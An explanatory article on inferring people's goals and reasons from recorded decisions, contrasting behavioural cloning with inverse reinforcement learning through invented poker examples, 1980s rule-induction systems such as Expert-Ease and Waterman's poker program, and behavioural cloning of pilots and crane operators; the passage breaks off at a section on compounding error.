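# Inferring a player's goals and reasons from observed decisions

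## What a record of decisions shows and what it leaves out

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all try to work out people's goals from their behaviour. They start with a record of what someone did in a series of situations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) lists several examples, including workers' choices between job offers, doctors' choices of treatment and the way expert pilots flew a helicopter. Each record shows the situation, the action and what came next, but not how much the person valued the result. A program trained on such a record can therefore become very good at predicting actions while representing the person's goals wrongly or not at all.

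### Two players who both call

Ada and Ben are invented poker players who sit at separate tables and face the same decision. An opponent has bet, and each of them can *call* (match the bet to stay in the hand) or *fold* (give up the hand). A call wins £5 with a 25% chance and otherwise loses £1, so on average it is worth 0.25 × £5 − 0.75 × £1 = £0.50. Both players call every time this situation comes up, and after a thousand hands their records are identical.

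If the stakes are 100 times higher, a call costs £100, may win £500 and is worth £50 on average. Ada still calls, because she wants as much money as possible on average. Ben likes money too, but he folds because he will not risk losing more than £50 on a bet. Nobody could have found this difference in the low-stakes records, because no decision in them put more than £50 at risk.

In poker, each player holds *private cards* that the opponents cannot see. The money that players *bet* goes into the *pot*, which goes to whoever has the best cards at the end, or to the last player who has not folded. Ada's pot held £5 before she called, so if she wins, she takes that £5 and gets her own £1 back. A player *bluffs* by betting with cards that are probably not the best, hoping that someone with better cards will fold.

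An observer could try to recover four things from these records. The first and simplest is the players' actions, which here means that Ada and Ben both called. The second is a choice rule, an if-then statement that links features of a situation to an action. An example is "if the chance of winning is above one in six, call", where one in six is the break-even point when the possible gain is five times the price. This rule fits both players perfectly at £1 but is wrong about Ben at £100. The third is the players' goals. Ada cares only about average winnings, while Ben also has a limit on how much he is willing to lose.

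A reason is the belief and goal that led to the action, so two people can share a goal and still have different reasons. Suppose a third player, Cleo, has the same goal and the same cards as Ada. Cleo calls because she thinks the opponent is bluffing one time in four. Ada calls because she thinks the opponent overrates weak cards and, one time in four, is betting a worse hand than hers in the belief that it is better. If both became convinced that this opponent never bluffs, Cleo would fold and Ada would still call.

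Learning programs can easily mix up goals and beliefs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a numerical statement of someone's goals often combines what the person wants for its own sake with what the person wants only as a means, and so includes beliefs about how to achieve those goals. The paper constructs a simple case in which even a slight mixture leads to very poor results, judged by the person's true goals. A program that concluded that Cleo likes calling suspicious bets would make a similar mistake, because it would predict that she keeps calling them even when she no longer has any reason to.

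### Decisions in symbols

The usual mathematical form for such problems is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action and receives a reward. Chance then settles the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares the economists' methods with the computer scientists', write it with five ingredients:

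- *S*, the set of states (for a poker player: the cards in view, the pot, the price of a call);
- *A*, the set of actions (call, fold, bet);
- *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- *r*(*s*, *a*), the reward, a number for how much the agent values taking action *a* in state *s*;
- *β*, a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that a reward *t* steps ahead counts for *β*^*t* of its face value.

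A *policy*, *π*(*a* | *s*), is a complete account of what the agent does, or with what probability, in each state. (Economists mostly keep the word for taxes and regulations.) The value of a policy from a starting state is the average total of discounted rewards that it brings:

*V*_*π*(*s*) = E_*π*[ Σ *β*^*t* *r*(*s*_*t*, *a*_*t*) | *s*_0 = *s* ], summed over *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

Poker needs some adjustment to fit this form. A player cannot see the opponent's cards, so the state has to represent what the player has seen so far, and the transition probabilities have to include the opponent's habits. This works only as long as those habits don't change.

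The reward function *r* represents the player's goal. Ada's reward is the money she wins or loses. Ben's is the same for gains and for losses up to £50, but a loss of £100 has a much lower reward, *b*. At £1, the two reward functions agree on every outcome that can occur. At £100, Ben folds if 0.25 × 500 + 0.75 × *b* is below zero, which means *b* is below about −167. An observer who sees him fold can infer only that *b* is below this threshold, so it could be −200 or −200,000.

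### Copying the policy, inferring the reward

*Behavioural cloning* tries to learn the demonstrator's policy. A programmer uses ordinary supervised learning to train a program on recorded pairs of state and action, so that it outputs the action the demonstrator took in each state. Rawat and Rust point out that this doesn't require assuming the demonstrator chose well. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a program that learns to turn right at a particular intersection because the expert driver did.

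*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), as Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Most methods guess a reward function, compute how an agent with that reward would act, compare the result with the record, adjust the guess, and repeat. Ng and Russell thought this worthwhile because a reward function is a more "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task than a policy is (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). If the driver turned right to reach a hospital and a barrier now blocks the road, a program with the correct reward function can plan another route, but the cloned program has learned only to turn right.

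The second step of that loop, from reward to action, needs a *rationality model*: an assumption about how beliefs and rewards produce actions, mistakes included. The most common one is *noisy rationality*, on which people choose better actions more often:

*π*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ_*a′* exp(*Q*(*s*, *a′*))

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and continuing in the same way afterwards. If value is measured in pounds, calling in Ada's £1 decision is worth 0.5 and folding 0, so a noisily rational Ada would call about 62% of the time. At £100 calling is worth 50, and she would almost always call. Under this model, Ben's fold at £100 is overwhelming evidence that his goal differs from Ada's. But an observer who assumed that players panic at high stakes could read the same fold as a mistake by someone with the same goal as Ada.

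Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most IRL algorithms assume some simple form of noisy optimality, and that data generated under these assumptions differ observably from human data. In Skalse's view, a complete account of how people get from preferences to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. So every rationality model in use is wrong to some degree, and the practical concern is how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred goals.

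Even the noise has more than one explanation. Economists usually assume that the person is responding each time to small considerations the observer can't see. Many computer scientists assume instead that the agent gets some value from varying its choices. Kang proves that, with suitably matched settings, the two accounts give every action the same probability, so no amount of recorded states and actions could distinguish them. Such a record alone therefore can't show whether an odd-looking call had a reason of its own, as the economists' account implies, or no reason at all.

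Kang's result is about *identifiability*, which means whether unlimited observations of a given kind would single out one answer. An observer can't tell from a thousand hands at £1, or even a million, whether a player has Ada's goal or Ben's. The missing stake size is only one obstacle. Even when an observer knows the complete policy, it is optimal under a large set of reward functions, which Ng and Russell already treated as a key difficulty. Kang proves that noisy rationality does not remove this difficulty, because some changes to the reward function leave the probability of every action unchanged.

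How much an observer can infer about a player's goals depends on the environment in which the player acts. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds that share reward features and differ only in layout. A learner taught in the first grid infers a reward function that works in both, but one taught in the second is left with a wider range of candidates, some of which fail in the first.

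### Changing the situation

Raising the stakes distinguished Ada from Ben. More generally, we can test a learned model by changing the stakes, the setting or the person's beliefs and checking whether the model's choices change as the person's would. Blocking the road distinguishes a driver who wants to reach the hospital from one who always turns right there. Learning that the opponent never bluffs distinguishes Cleo's reason for calling from Ada's. It is easier to show that a model is wrong this way than to show that it is right, since a model that matches Ben's choices at £100 may still be wrong about him at £10,000.

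Accurate predictions in situations like the recorded ones don't show that a program has identified a player's goals or reasons. Researchers usually hold back part of the record, train the program on the rest and count how many of the held-back decisions it predicts. But if every hand in the record cost £1, a program that mistakes Ben for Ada will predict all the held-back decisions correctly, and adding more £1 hands won't reveal the mistake. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, grades evidence in a similar way. Held-back journeys test how well a model predicts choices for the same population, road network and range of actions. Testing the model in a different setting shows whether it still predicts well there. To check whether it has recovered people's preferences, researchers need actual interventions,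 or artificial data in which they set the preferences themselves.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) randomly generated small artificial decision problems with 20 states and five actions. Within each set of ten problems, the expert's reward stayed the same but the effects of actions differed. When those differences did not affect what the expert's behaviour revealed about the reward, all the methods, including cloning, did about equally well. The researchers then made the settings more varied, gave each method 100 demonstrations and tested the results on 1,000 settings that no method had seen. The figures below show how far each method fell short of the expert's performance in the worst of those settings, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

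| Method | Training settings all about equally unlike | Training settings unlike to varying degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one setting | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one setting | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One policy copied across varied settings | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, ten settings in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, learner picks each setting | 2.86 | 12.63 |

IRL from a single setting did worse than plain cloning. The reward it found was one of many that fitted the demonstrations, and that setting gave no evidence for choosing among them. In the first column, most of the improvement came from training on more than one setting, since even cloning got down to 4.91 that way. In the second column, IRL did clearly better only when the learner could choose which setting to watch the expert in next. In a separate test with mazes, the learner often picked mazes in which the expert could not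 reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which revealed that it valued all the reachable squares equally.

These experts were simulated to be noisily rational, and the learner had the correct model of their rationality from the start. A learner studying real people doesn't have that advantage. The closest real case in Rawat and Rust is Danish car tax. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate had varied so little that a model that only summarised past purchases could have shown very little about the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what car owners valued from their choices under the high tax, then computed how they would buy and trade cars under other rates. By that calculation, a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce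 carbon dioxide emissions. These results come from a simulation, so any errors in the estimated preferences would affect them.

It is often possible to predict or imitate a player's decisions without knowing the player's goals. If Denmark had changed its car tax many times, a summary of how buyers responded could have predicted their response to the next change without any account of what they wanted. Rawat and Rust accept that such models can predict behavior, but add that the models cannot show who would be better off. Tran and colleagues likewise accept that a policy, meaning a mapping from situations to actions, is enough for prediction. Skalse observes that when engineers use inverse reinforcement learning only to imitate someone, the inferred preferences need not be the true ones as long as they help the imitation. A program that only has to replace a player at the same stakes and against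 the same opponents can copy the player's bluffs without representing what a bluff is for.

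## Poker rules learned from a player's decisions

In the 1980s many engineers were building *expert systems*, programs that make judgements people would normally ask a specialist to make. Specialists often find it hard to explain how they decide, but they can give examples of their decisions. Some engineers therefore turned to *rule induction*, a procedure that produces decision rules from recorded examples. Poker is hard for this method because a good player sometimes deliberately bets a bad hand, and the record does not include the reason.

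### A copy that never bluffs

In an invented example, a player named Dan faces one opponent. The pot holds 100 chips, and Dan can either bet another 100 or *check*, which means betting nothing. If he checks, both players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. If he bets, the opponent can call or fold. The opponent always has a middling hand, which beats all of Dan's weak hands and loses to all his strong ones. Over 100 hands, Dan gets 40 strong hands and 60 weak ones. He bets all the strong hands and 20 of the weak ones.

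Suppose that someone gives this record to ID3, a rule-induction procedure that Quinlan (1986) describes in *Induction of Decision Trees*. ID3 builds a *decision tree*, a series of questions about the situation that ends in a predicted decision. To choose each question, it measures how uncertain the decisions are and picks the question whose answer removes the most uncertainty. If a fraction *p* of the decisions in a group are bets, the uncertainty in bits is

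*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Dan bets 60 hands out of 100, so the uncertainty about whether he bets starts at *H*(0.6), or about 0.97 bits. Once we know whether his hand is strong, no uncertainty remains for the 40 strong hands and 0.92 bits remain for each of the 60 weak ones, an average of 0.55 bits per hand. Asking about hand strength therefore removes about 0.42 bits of uncertainty.

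If the record contains no other feature, the tree cannot divide the weak hands any further. It has to predict one action for all of them, and it predicts a check because Dan usually checks weak hands. The rule is therefore "if the hand is strong, bet; otherwise check". It matches 80 of Dan's 100 decisions and never predicts a bluff.

An opponent who notices this can fold every time the copy bets. The copy then wins the 100-chip pot with its 40 strong hands and nothing with the rest, an average of 40 chips a hand. Dan averages 60 chips a hand whatever the opponent does. If the opponent always folds, Dan wins 100 chips on each of his 60 bets, for a total of 6,000. If the opponent always calls, Dan wins 200 chips on each of his 40 strong hands and loses 100 on each of his 20 bluffs, which also totals 6,000.

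The two totals are equal because of how often Dan bluffs. When the pot is *P* and the bet is *B*, a caller risks *B* to win *P* + *B*. If a fraction *q* of the bets are bluffs, a call is worth on average

*q*(*P* + *B*) − (1 − *q*)*B* = *q*(*P* + 2*B*) − *B*

This is zero when *q* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*), so the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. For a pot-sized bet, *q* is one third, which is Dan's rate (20 bluffs in 60 bets). For a half-pot bet, it is one quarter.

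A second kind of copy could keep Dan's bluffing rate by betting one weak hand in three at random. At this bet size it would win as much as Dan does, but it would match only about 73 in 100 of his recorded decisions, because it would agree with him on any weak hand with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9. The copy that never bluffs would match more, so anyone who chose between them by counting matches would choose that one. The scoring method is part of the problem, since a score that rewarded accurate probabilities would favour the second copy.

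Suppose the bet falls to 50 chips while the pot stays at 100. If the second copy still bluffs one time in three, each call earns the opponent about 16.7 chips on average. A player who wanted to prevent that would bet only about 13 of the 60 weak hands. The table gives average winnings per hand against an opponent who knows the policy and makes the best reply to it.

| Policy | Recorded decisions matched | Chips per hand, bet of 100 | Chips per hand, bet of 50 |
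|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, never bluffs | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| Copy with a fixed bluffing rate | about 73% | 60 | 50 |
| Player who adjusts the rate to the bet | – | 60 | 53.3 |

Dan's record does not show whether he would adjust. He may bluff one time in three because he has worked out the formula, or he may do it out of habit, in which case he would be as easy to exploit at the lower bet as the second copy is. He may also believe that this particular opponent folds too often, in which case he would bluff more if the opponent became even more timid. If the record also contained many half-pot bets, a program could learn the right bluffing rate for those without representing any of these reasons, but it would still have no basis for choosing a rate at a bet size missing from the record.

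Programmers who copy real players must also decide how to measure success. Rubin and Watson built SARTRE, a program for two-player Texas hold'em that handles new situations by reusing stored hands played by strong players. They judged it by how closely its performance approached that of the expert it had copied. By that standard, Dan's second copy would do better than the decision tree as long as the bet stayed at 100.

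### What a trainer can add

An earlier poker program received much more than a list of decisions. Waterman (1968), in *Machine Learning of Heuristics*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford, describes a program that learned how to bet in a two-player game of five-card draw. In this game each player receives five private cards and may replace up to three of them. The program represented its situation with seven features:

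- the value of its own hand;
- the size of the pot;
- the last bet;
- the ratio of the pot to that bet;
- how many cards the opponent had replaced;
- an estimate of how easy the opponent was to bluff;
- an estimate of how cautiously the opponent played.

The program kept its choice rules in an ordered list and followed the first one that fitted the situation. Before training, the list had only one rule, which fitted every situation and made the program act at random.

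During training, the program played against a human opponent, and after each of the program's decisions a trainer said whether it was acceptable. If it was not, the trainer supplied a better decision, the features relevant to that decision, and a justification that placed each feature in a category. For instance, a trainer might recommend folding, name the program's hand and the last bet as the relevant features, and explain that the hand was poor and the bet was large.

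The program then corrected its list in the following way.

1. It turned the advice into a new rule and, where necessary, changed its definitions of words such as "large" so that they fitted the present situation.
2. If the list still produced the wrong decision, the program looked above the faulty rule for one with the same form as the new rule. Such a rule led to the recommended decision and tested the same features in the same direction. If there was one, the program widened it to cover the present situation.
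3. Otherwise it looked below the faulty rule. If it found a suitable rule there, it widened that rule and narrowed the faulty one, along with any others in between that would have applied first.
4. If this failed too, it inserted the new rule directly above the faulty one.

Widening kept the list short, since otherwise every correction would have added a rule. Waterman gives an example from an imaginary game, in which a rule applied only when a quantity *C* was above 9. The trainer recommended the same action when *C* was 7 and explained that *C* was large, so the program lowered the threshold to 6 instead of adding a rule. To keep the program from generalising too far, the programmer limited how far a threshold could move, in this example to 3.

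Waterman contrasted this with how Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned from books. That program received positions and recommended moves, but no list of relevant features or justification for the moves. It could work these out by looking ahead and comparing the current position with those the recommended move led to. Waterman did not think this would work in poker, because a player cannot see enough of the game to construct the tree of possible continuations in advance.

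The justifications were still not reasons in the sense of a goal and a belief. "The hand is poor and the last bet was large" leaves out the goal of losing as little as possible and the belief that the opponent probably has better cards. Ada and Cleo called the same bet because of different beliefs about the opponent, but as trainers they could have justified the call in the same words.

Waterman put a good deal of poker strategy into the program before training began. Its possible actions included a "large bluff bet" and the largest bet that would not make the opponent fold, and Waterman supplied the formulas for calculating such bets. Because he had already defined these actions, training only had to teach the program when to use them. For example, it could learn a rule to bluff when it had a poor hand and the opponent was easily bluffed.

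### Five versions of the poker program

The thesis compares five versions of the program, each playing the same experienced human opponent. In each test, the program and the opponent first played 25 deals. A day later they played the same deals again with the hands exchanged, so neither side could gain by getting better cards. Extra hands before and after the first session made the deals harder for the opponent to remember.

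| Version | Where its rules came from | Number of rules | Winnings compared with the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | One rule: act at random | 1 | 71% less |
| Built-in | Written by hand | 28 | Slightly more |
| Manual training | Corrections from a human trainer | 26 | 6.8% less |
| Automatic training | Corrections from the built-in version | 19 | About the same |
| Implicit training | Deductions from statements about the game | 14 | Somewhat less |

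Twenty-five deals, each played twice against one person, are too few to rank the last four versions. The difference between acting at random and following any of the learned lists is much larger than the differences among those versions.

The automatic version is the most informative about copying, because its trainer was a program whose rules anyone could read. After 29 corrections, Waterman compared the decisions of trainer and trainee in 50 consecutive situations and found that they agreed close to 100% of the time. But their rules were quite different. The trainer had 28 rules and the trainee had 19. Some of the trainer's rules depended on how cautiously the opponent played, while none of the trainee's rules had a condition involving this feature.

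Waterman says the list is shorter because training left out rules for situations that seldom arise. A long series of hands against an unusually cautious opponent might therefore have revealed a difference that the 50 situations did not. The trainee matched the decisions almost perfectly without recovering the rules behind them, even though every correction came with a justification.

Only the implicit version, which had no trainer, worked from a stated goal. Waterman told it to maximise its own score. It started with a set of logical statements about poker, including the rules. When a call exposed the opponent's cards, the program worked backwards from the goal through these statements to find which decision would have achieved it. It then used that decision in place of a trainer's advice.

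The justifications came from a table, which listed a small pot and a small last bet as reasons for a low bet, for example. Whenever a feature bore on a particular decision, the table gave it the same role, although the role of some features also depended on whether the program's hand was good. The program initially assumed that every feature was relevant and dropped some when a rule turned out to be too narrow.

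After 57 corrections, this version's decisions agreed with the deductions 82% of the time. Waterman thought the main obstacle was that the deductions used the opponent's cards, which the program did not have when it had to act. Two situations could therefore be identical in the information available to the program but have different "correct" decisions. The program also learned nothing from hands that ended in a fold, including successful bluffs, because the opponent's cards stayed hidden.

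Waterman writes that researchers who want an intelligent game-playing program judge it by how well it plays, while those who want to simulate human thought judge it by how closely its moves match a person's. Later work on poker often used the first standard. Schweizer and Panitzek's survey of early poker programs discusses two articles from 1977 and 1978 in which Findler compared many strategies, some fixed and some able to learn. Such a contest can show which strategy wins most. Neither standard tests whether a program has the same reasons for its moves as a human player.

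### Decisions without justifications

Expert-Ease, a commercial package of the 1980s for microcomputers such as the IBM PC, did not need the trainer's justifications. *Computer Chronicles Revisited 20* recounts that it needed only examples of previous decisions, tasks or diagnoses. In one demonstration, a system built with an anaesthetist's help asked about the symptoms of a patient with breathing problems and suggested a diagnosis. According to Bratko and Michie's *Some comments on rule induction*, the package used an extension of ID3 that could handle numbers.

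The user of Expert-Ease listed up to 31 *attributes* (features) and, for each example, entered their values and the expert's decision. Unlike Waterman's trainer, the user did not say which attributes mattered in a particular case or why.

Dan's record would have immediately produced contradictions in Expert-Ease, because he bet some weak hands and checked others, and the record contains nothing else to distinguish them. A contradiction was two examples with the same attributes but different decisions, and the user could remove it by adding an attribute. The distributors also warned customers not to use the package where chance played an important part, as it does when a player bluffs at random.

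The user could have removed the contradiction by adding an attribute that has nothing to do with Dan's play. If the record included the number of each hand, from 1 to 100, a tree could reproduce all his decisions but be useless for predicting hand 101. Bloomfield, in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, a critical study of Expert-Ease, takes a similar example from an earlier critic, John Fox. If every patient in a set of medical records is a different age, age perfectly separates the diagnoses, whether or not it has any bearing on them. An expert would notice this problem, but Bloomfield points out that more plausible attributes may be just as irrelevant and harder to spot. In poker, an example might be how long the opponent had hesitated.

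Bratko and Michie reply that newer programs could reliably detect irrelevant attributes, even in noisy data, if the set of examples was not too small. Such a program would probably reject the number of the hand. It would then have only hand strength to use again and, if it had to predict one action, would return to the rule of never bluffing.

### The line that Expert-Ease missed

Bloomfield also tested the package on a problem with a very simple answer. The examples were ten points on a plane, each marked "yes" if it was on the line *Y* = *X* and "no" if it was not. For instance, (3, 3) and (6, 6) were marked "yes", and (6, 7) was marked "no". A person soon sees that *X* and *Y* must be equal for a "yes". Expert-Ease instead divided the plane into "yes" and "no" areas that fitted the ten examples, and it would have classified any new point by the area it fell in.

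The reason is that the program could compare only one attribute at a time with a fixed number, as in "is *X* less than 4?", so its areas were rectangles. Any rectangle containing more than one whole-number point also contains a point off the line. To be right everywhere, the tree would have needed a separate "yes" area for each of the 65,534 whole numbers the package accepted, and the package could handle only about 300 examples.

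Waterman's thesis had already explained that, in general, a learner can succeed with only a few rules if similar situations usually call for the same decision, but may need a rule for every situation if they call for different ones. Separating points on a diagonal line from points off it is an extreme case of the latter, at least for a program that cannot compare *X* with *Y*.

Bratko and Michie thought the test showed nothing new, because any rule, including one written by hand, is limited by the language available for stating it. They correctly pointed out that the program could have found the simple rule if the user had added an attribute that was true whenever *X* equalled *Y*, but the user would already have had to know that this equality mattered.

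The same is true of Dan's bluffs. A rule based on the fraction *B*/(*P* + 2*B*) could adjust his bluffing to bets of any size. But someone could supply that fraction as an attribute only after understanding that he was trying to leave the opponent with nothing to gain from calling. Waterman had similarly given the poker program an estimate of how easily the opponent could be bluffed.

### Whether an induced rule is the expert's own

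Bloomfield's main question was whether an induced rule describes one that the expert uses but cannot state, or is just one way to account for the expert's success, with no counterpart in the expert's thinking. Some engineers tried to guard against the second possibility by asking the expert whether the rule looked plausible, but a rule can look plausible to an expert who has never used it. Bloomfield also mentions the Dreyfus brothers' more radical view that experts do not use rules at all and rely on intuition built up from experience.

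There is some reason to doubt that the trees were the experts' own rules. Bloomfield reports that adding a single example could sometimes make Expert-Ease produce a substantially different tree, with questions about attributes that the previous tree had not used, even though the expert's reasoning had not changed. Other induction programs would also tend to produce different trees from the same examples. Cendrowska (1987) adds that the trees ID3 produces can be incomprehensible and make it harder to provide explanations.

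Bratko and Michie's best evidence for induction comes from a 1976 experiment on soybean diseases. Rules that an expert had written by hand diagnosed 83% of the test cases correctly, while rules that a program induced from the expert's examples diagnosed over 99% correctly. (Michie was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease, according to a declaration in the article.) The result is a good argument for induction where the aim is accurate diagnosis, but it doesn't answer Bloomfield's question, because a rule can identify a disease correctly without being the one the expert uses.

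This result counts against the idea that we could recover an expert's reasoning simply by asking for it. The expert's stated rules did much worse than rules drawn from the expert's own examples, so they had probably left something out. Dan might likewise say he bluffs "when it feels right" and still keep very close to one bluff in three.

### Asking why

People who disagreed about rule induction could still agree that an expert system must do more than make good decisions. Michie wrote elsewhere that it must match the quality of the expert's decisions and also be able to give reasons and justifications. On this view, a program that makes good decisions but cannot explain them in terms the expert understands may be very valuable, but it is not an expert system.

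*More comments on rule induction*, Bloomfield's rejoinder to Bratko and Michie, argues that an interviewer has a large advantage over an induction program. The interviewer can make the expert justify every piece of knowledge and can write rules that include causes, while the program has only the examples. When a user adds an attribute to remove a contradiction, the user still has to ask the expert why that attribute should matter, which is the kind of slow questioning that induction was supposed to make unnecessary.

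Interviews have weaknesses too. Bloomfield notes that an expert who talks to an engineer is playing an artificial role and may say what the engineer wants to hear. The questions can also push the expert into a way of thinking that has little to do with how they solve problems. An explanation from an interview is therefore further evidence about a person's reasons, but it can be wrong.

*Interactive Induction* describes a compromise that combines the two methods. The expert adds knowledge beyond the examples and checks the induced rules as they develop. The program can still, in principle, find rules that the expert did not know or could not put into words.

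Gruber (1989), in *A Method for Acquiring Strategic Knowledge*, applied this idea to decisions about what to do next. Gruber was interested in actions, such as medical tests, that change both the world and what the agent believes about it. A doctor may order a test mainly to learn something, but a record of the tests ordered would not show what the doctor hoped to learn. Gruber's program collected particular decisions, and the expert's justification for each, in a dialogue with the expert. It then generalised these cases into broader rules under the expert's guidance.

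Gruber notes that both the power and the limitations of this method come from the way it represents strategic knowledge. A justification helps only if the program has terms to record it. Waterman's trainer could say that a bet was large, but not that Dan was bluffing to stop the opponent from gaining by a call. If Dan could give that explanation to a program that could represent it, the program could use the formula to work out how often he should bluff at any bet size. The explanation could also be tested, because if it is correct, Dan should bet about 13 of his 60 weak hands instead of 20 when the bet falls from 100 chips to 50.

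## Flight simulators: copying a pilot's actions and learning his goals

Dan could at least try to explain why he bluffs, but a pilot holding a plane level makes many small corrections, mostly without thinking, and usually can't say what prompted each one. In the early 1990s a group that included Donald Michie tried to get round this by recording what pilots did and inducing rules from the record. Michie also introduced the name "behavioural cloning" for this method, according to Šuc and Bratko's *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints* (1999).

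### Ninety flights

For *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) modified a flight simulator to log a person's actions at the controls. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the experiment in detail. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times. They took off and climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right towards a landmark, turned left to head back, lined up with the runway, descended and landed.

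Whenever a pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps, the simulator recorded the action along with the plane's position, speed, angles and control settings. A flight could produce 1,000 of these events, and the full record had about 90,000.

The record did not show which moment had prompted each of the pilot's actions. People take at least a second to react to something sudden, and pilots often prepare a response before it is needed. The researchers therefore estimated a delay and paired each action with the state of the plane that much earlier.

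They then used C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, to build decision trees. They kept the three pilots' records apart because people fly the same plan in different ways. One pilot may hold a steady altitude with the throttle and another with the *elevators*, which tilt the nose up or down. C4.5 built 28 trees for each pilot. Each of the seven stages of the flight had four trees, one each for the elevators, the *rollers* (which bank the plane), the thrust and the flaps.

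Some trees were very simple. One pilot's elevator tree for take-off amounted to "once the plane is moving, pull the stick back until the nose is 4 degrees up". The copy reacted with the same delay as a person, so the nose kept rising to about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot usually reached. The trees could also work together without any link between them. In the left turn, the roller tree banked the plane, and the elevator tree responded to the bank by raising the nose.

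The copies flew the whole plan very smoothly. The researchers had cut each tree back to the smallest version that could still control the plane, which seems to have removed many of the pilots' slips and the corrections that followed them.

The trees did not contain the flight plan, however. Code the researchers wrote by hand worked out which stage the flight had reached and switched to the next set of trees. The trees only linked situations to actions, so they did not represent the purpose of a turn or a descent.

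### Learning goals and effects separately

Bain and Sammut report that such a copy could fail completely in a situation outside the range of its training data. It could not work out a new way to reach a goal, because it had no representation of goals or of how its actions would achieve them. Šuc and Bratko describe the same weakness in copies of crane operators and other skilled people. The copies often failed when the task changed slightly, and typically well under half of the copies a program produced could do even the original task.

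Bain and Sammut's remedy, a method called GRAIL, learns two sets of rules from the pilot's record. One set predicts the pilot's goal, such as a particular nose angle at a given height and distance from the runway. The other predicts the effects of the controls. One of its rules was that an elevator setting of −0.28 makes the nose angle rise at a rate of 3. If the target angle is 20 and the present angle is 17, the program looks for a rule whose effect is close to the difference, 3, and sets the elevators to −0.28.

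| | Original method | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off: lines of code | 221 | 65 |
| Take-off: recorded flights used | 30 | 1 |
| Landing: lines of code | 8,542 | 680 |
| Landing: recorded flights used | 30 | 5 |

The saving in data is smaller than the number of flights suggests, because GRAIL sampled about every 0.2 seconds, while the original method used only the moments when the pilot changed a control. GRAIL approached the runway reasonably well but did not yet land as well as the best earlier copies. Bain and Sammut expected it to cope better with changed conditions but had not yet shown this.

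Šuc and Bratko had stronger evidence from a simulated container crane. The operator moves a trolley to a target position and lowers the load, and the hard part is to stop the load swinging. A program learned from the record of the fastest of six students how the trolley's speed depended on its position and the rope's angle. The researchers reduced the equation to a qualitative rule: go faster as the rope angle increases, speed up in the first part of the journey and slow down in the second. A separate model of the crane, learned from the recorded movements, then found the forces that would produce the desired speed.

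To see whether the exact numbers mattered, they generated 90 random controllers that all obeyed the qualitative rule. Of these, 75 finished within 180 seconds and another six within 360. They also tried 30 random controllers from six altered starting states. Decision trees that copy a pilot's actions usually fail this test, but the controllers succeeded in 162 of the 180 runs, the same 90% as from the normal start.

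The program learned from the student how to control the swing, but the researchers supplied the part of the goal that specified where the load should go. The rule learned for the rope would have left its length at 30.7 instead of the target of 32, so they added the missing 1.3. They also required every controller to stop the trolley at the target.

The same is true of the best flying results. Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, asked three pilots to fly a circuit through eight square "windows" in the sky and land. A program learned rules from the flight records, which included the angle between the plane's direction and the next window. One such rule was "the further the window is to the left, the more you bank to the left". A simple version set the bank to 1.8 times the angle, so a window 10 degrees to the left called for a bank of 18 degrees. The system then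 used a model of the aircraft, also learned from the recorded flights, to find the stick position that would bring the plane closest to that bank.

The researchers chose ten copies that had completed the original circuit and tested them in conditions absent from the pilots' recordings. All ten managed the circuit in turbulence, either fully or with a few near misses. Eight managed a changed circuit with a climbing turn to the right, although the pilots had made all their turns to the left. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut also had copies apply what they had learned to a path with new manoeuvres.

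These copies could turn right because the researchers gave them the location of the next window. Someone had to know already that the angle to the window mattered, as with the attribute that Expert-Ease lacked in the line problem. The copies' rule for airspeed was less flexible. It depended on the distance from the runway, so it might not have suited a very different flight plan.

In *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, Camacho and Brazdil (2001) gave their program the goals directly. One of the researchers flew 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16, each with a randomly chosen altitude, bank angle and final heading. They used half of the flights to build a copy of the pilot. The copy checked whether the plane had strayed from these targets, made a correction if necessary, and waited to see the effect. It completed all 90 turns without crashing and held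 the climb rate and bank angle closer to their targets than the human pilot had, but not the altitude.

Separating goals from effects made the copies much better at handling changes, but it is less clear that any of these programs learned what a pilot wanted. GRAIL came closest because it learned target angles from the record, though those applied to one stage of one flight plan.

### How small mistakes add up

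A copy can also fail when the task hasn't changed. If it drifts slightly off course, it enters a situation that is rare in the pilot's recorded flights, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and take it further off course. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

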